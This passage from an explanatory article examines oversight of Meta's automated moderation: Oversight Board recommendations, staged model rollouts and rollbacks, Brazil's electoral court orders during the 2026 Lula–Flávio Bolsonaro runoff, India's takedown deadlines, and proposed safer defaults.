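The Board can only recommend rule changes. Meta must respond but can refuse, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* explains. In March 2026, after the Haifa case, the Board recommended a separate rule for AI-generated content, more frequent use of "High Risk" labels, better automated detection, and clear penalties for failing to disclose AI use, according to TechSpot. Meta declined the separate rule in May, but the rules it announced in December include penalties for non-disclosure. The Board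 seems to have got much of what it wanted on penalties, although Meta may have had other reasons for the change.

Meta also decides when a recommendation is complete. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta listed 89 recommendations or groups of recommendations and marked 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term. It closed the other two without further updates.

Meta can mark a Board recommendation as complete without doing everything the Board asked for. The Board wanted research on whether Meta's penalties deter accounts that repeatedly break its misinformation rules, and said it would consider this done when Meta shared the results and published a summary. Meta marked the item as complete and partly implemented. In its explanation, Meta cited policy updates and internal changes, but no research results.

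### How can a company change a system safely?

An operator can first run a new model on live posts and record what it would have done, while the old system still makes the decisions. Reviewers then check a sample of the posts on which the two disagree. They might discover, before any satirist loses a post, that the new model would remove satire in one language. A trial like this can't show how adversaries will respond, because they can't see the new model's decisions yet.

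The next step is to use the new model on a small share of posts. Suppose the old system makes 1,000 wrongful removals a day, the new model would make 2,000 at full scale, and one wrongful removal in ten leads to a successful appeal. If the new model handles 1% of posts, successful appeals in that group rise from one a day to two. Staff would need about nine days of data to be confident that the rise wasn't chance, and by then the model would have made about 90 extra mistakes. With a full launch, they would have enough data after about two hours, but the model would have made about the same number of extra mistakes.

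So far the two approaches do equal harm. But if appeals take three days to decide, the small release adds another 30 mistakes while staff wait for the results, and the full launch adds 3,000. A staged release is therefore most valuable when errors take a long time to discover, as they often do with disinformation.

Automatic alarms can shorten the delay by alerting staff to sudden changes in the number of removals. They have to monitor each language and type of rule separately. If removals tripled in a language that normally accounts for 2% of them, the total would rise by only 4%, which staff could easily mistake for normal variation. A sudden fall should also set off an alarm, since it may mean that a filter has stopped catching fakes.

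Rolling a system back to an earlier version stops new mistakes but doesn't undo old ones. To undo them, the operator has to know which version made each decision, check the affected posts again, and cancel any penalties that followed. Those penalties can affect a whole account. In September 2026 Meta disabled the advertising account of Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's re-election campaign. Exame's *Campanha de Lula acusa Meta de favorecer Flávio* (2026) reports the campaign's claim that Meta later acknowledged disabling the account because of two earlier restrictions it had wrongly treated as serious. Restoring the posts or ads behind those restrictions would not by itself have restored the account.

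Emergency settings also need an end date. If the thresholds Meta lowered in October 2023 had expired after a week, someone would have had to justify each renewal to keep them in place.

#### What evidence is there for Meta's safeguards?

Meta describes several of these controls. It requires each model to meet accuracy benchmarks before launch and releases it in phases, while staff watch for unexpected changes and can quickly adjust the model. Meta also reports that in an early test, its systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It does not give the benchmarks, the number of models that failed them, or how often it has withdrawn a model after launch.

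Most of the public evidence comes from failures. The bug that more than doubled false positives in late 2025 and the No Kings suspension both got past Meta's checks. These failures don't show that the safeguards are generally weak, because outsiders never hear about the faulty models that staff stop in testing. Meta could provide much better evidence by publishing a log of serious faults that lists when each one began, when staff noticed it, when they stopped it, how many users it affected and how many posts Meta restored.

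### Brazil's electoral court intervenes

In October 2026, a court forced Meta to explain and change its systems within days. Brazil's presidential runoff between Lula and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro was set for 25 October, and Lula's campaign had accused Meta of restricting posts that supported him while leaving up fakes that attacked him.

To support the first claim, the campaign cited 1,121 reports, collected by the organisation CTRL+Z, of pro-Lula profiles being removed, restricted or shown to fewer people. To support the second, it cited 255 suspect profiles that had drawn 58 million views in a month, and a survey by the fact-checking agency Lupa. The survey found that 61 of 64 synthetic items identified between 1 and 5 October were still available, according to JD1 Notícias' *TSE dá 48 horas para Meta explicar possível redução de alcance* (2026).

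Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze considered this evidence largely indirect. On 10 October he gave Meta 48 hours to list every measure it had taken since 16 August against Lula's official profiles and the other accounts named in the complaint. Meta had to give the date, time and reason for each measure and say whether software or a person had started it (Exame, *TSE dá 48h para dona do Instagram explicar suposta redução de alcance*, 2026). The judge pointed out that only Meta controlled the relevant systems and records (*TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula*, 2026).

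The campaign then complained about Meta's image generator. Prompts with Lula's name and his ballot number, 13, produced no picture, while prompts with Bolsonaro's name and number, 22, did. Meta replied that it had temporarily banned images of all candidates, and had since extended the ban to prompts that used only a first name and a ballot number. Bellizze's preliminary view was that the filter enforcing the ban had malfunctioned, but he saw no evidence that the unequal treatment was intentional or systematic, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *TSE determina isonomia após IA da Meta barrar imagens de Lula* (2026).

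#### What did the court order?

On 15 October Bellizze ordered Meta to treat the two campaigns equally in its feeds, recommendations, search results and AI tool, or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day, Gulf News' *Brazil's Lula wins electoral court challenge against Meta* reported. Meta could still restrict posts under electoral rules, court orders, or existing policies that it applied equally to both sides, according to El Comercio's *Autoridad electoral de Brasil prohíbe a Meta limitar contenidos*.

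The order also set deadlines. If software blocked a campaign's advertising, Meta had two hours to reassess the block and justify it to the court. Correio Braziliense's *TSE proíbe Meta de limitar alcance de Lula e Flávio* (2026) reports that Meta had 24 hours to investigate the 255 profiles and 48 hours to check whether 1,204 posts carried the right AI labels.

Bellizze said the order was urgent because electoral law banned new synthetic content and paid promotion from 22 October, and a failure in the last days of the campaign could not be repaired after the vote. By the following evening, four of the court's seven judges had voted to uphold his order, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *TSE tem maioria para ordenar que Meta garanta isonomia a candidatos* (2026).

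By 20 October the court had given Meta another 24 hours to prove it was complying, and Bellizze had warned that the fine could double. Diario de Pernambuco's *TSE aperta cerco sobre atuação da Meta na reta final da eleição* (2026) reports that Brazil's data protection authority had separately asked Meta to explain its human review and how it handles appeals against automated decisions.

Meta admitted technical problems, said many had also affected users outside Brazil, and denied favouring either candidate. The newspaper Folha de São Paulo reported internal messages in which staff acknowledged that restrictions had hurt Lula's Instagram accounts. Meta answered that the messages concerned only how serious the faults were, according to UA.News' *Brazilian court orders Meta to treat candidates equally*. Both accounts could be true, because a technical fault can harm one candidate more than another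 without anyone intending it.

Compared with the other bodies, the court was extremely fast.

| Who intervened | What they can do | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe | Recommend that a platform change a decision | 65 days on average |
| Oversight Board | Order Meta to change a decision, and recommend new rules | 91 days from selecting the campaigner case |
| European Commission | Make changes to Meta's appeals system binding | 31 months from opening proceedings |
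| Brazil's electoral court | Order Meta to change how it treats campaigns | Five days from the first order |

Bellizze acted quickly and on weaker evidence, before he could establish why the restrictions had happened. He limited the risk by ordering equal treatment and quick review instead of deciding which side's posts deserved more viewers. But a company that faces a daily fine under the order for restricting a candidate unequally might hesitate to act against that candidate's fakes, even when its rules allow it to.

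### What happens when governments set the deadline?

Governments can also order platforms to take content down. Rules India notified in February 2026 cut the deadline for complying with a court or government takedown order from 36 hours to three. The shorter deadline is much better for stopping a fake that is spreading quickly, but it leaves much less time to check whether the order is justified.

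Suppose 600 orders arrive in one evening and each takes 20 minutes to check properly, which adds up to 200 hours of work. With six reviewers on duty around the clock, the platform could finish within 36 hours. To finish within three hours, it would need 67 reviewers working at once. If the platform risks a penalty only for leaving content up, removing everything without checking is cheaper.

The two-hour deadline in Brazil required Meta to review a restriction, whereas the Indian deadline is for imposing one. Both require people to be on duty, but a company that runs out of time has a reason to remove posts under the Indian rule and to restore them under the Brazilian order.

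Governments may also abuse their power over platforms. Popular Information reports that in October 2025 US Attorney General Pam Bondi said her department had asked Meta to shut down a Facebook page called "ICE Sighting-Chicagoland" (ICE is the US immigration enforcement agency). Meta complied. Users can hardly challenge such a request if neither the government nor the platform discloses it.

The Brazilian order was public and gave reasons, and other judges voted on it, which makes abuse easier to detect. Even so, the complaint came from a sitting president's campaign. Another judge on the same court barred a member of Congress and an influencer from reposting material that the court had already banned, including "substantially identical" versions. Lula's coalition had accused both men of spreading disinformation to help Bolsonaro. The court still allowed their posts to circulate without paid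 promotion.

Court orders about content are politically riskier than orders about procedure, because the court has to decide what people may say. Content orders are sometimes necessary, for example when a fake gives voters the wrong election date. In most other cases, a court could probably do more good and less damage by making the platform disclose its records, explain its restrictions and review them on time.

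### Safer defaults

Some proposals would reduce the harm before anyone has to appeal or go to court. One is a short hold, which stops a suspicious post from spreading until someone has checked it. The hold ends automatically if nobody checks the post in time, so with a four-hour limit, an innocent user would lose at most four hours. But a disinformation campaign could overload the reviewers. If they can check 500 held posts in four hours and the campaign triggers 5,000 holds, 90% will lapse unchecked. An operator could reduce the damage by checking the posts with the largest expected audience first, and by letting staff extend a hold only when they record a reason.

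Demoting posts before resorting to removal keeps mistakes easy to undo, but users may never find out that their posts were demoted. Lula's campaign struggled to prove that Meta had reduced the campaign's reach, and a judge had to demand the company's records. Ordinary users don't have a campaign's legal help, so frequent demotion would be a poor safeguard unless the platform told people about it.

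Notifying users of every restriction would help adversaries learn what the filters catch, which is the usual objection to it, but the harm is probably smaller than it seems. Someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts can already work out which posts the platform has demoted by comparing view counts across the accounts, which a person with one account can't do. Notices would therefore give honest users more new information than they would give a large campaign. A platform could delay a notice for a few hours while it investigated a suspected network, provided that it sent the notice eventually.

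A platform could also give a named person the power to halt automatic enforcement. This would help when a fault affects many users at once and individual appeals are too slow. Switching off the whole system could be dangerous, because a filter that wrongly removes news may also be blocking thousands of scams. The person therefore needs narrower options, such as suspending one rule in one language, returning to the previous model, or replacing removals with labels.

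Someone would have to be on duty at night and on election days, with live figures on removals and successful appeals. Executives and politicians would also put pressure on that person. A platform could let one person halt a system for up to 24 hours but require a second person to approve any extension. It could also publish the reason each time. Staff would need to practise rolling back a model, because without a drill the company can't know whether it would take ten minutes or two days on the eve of an election.
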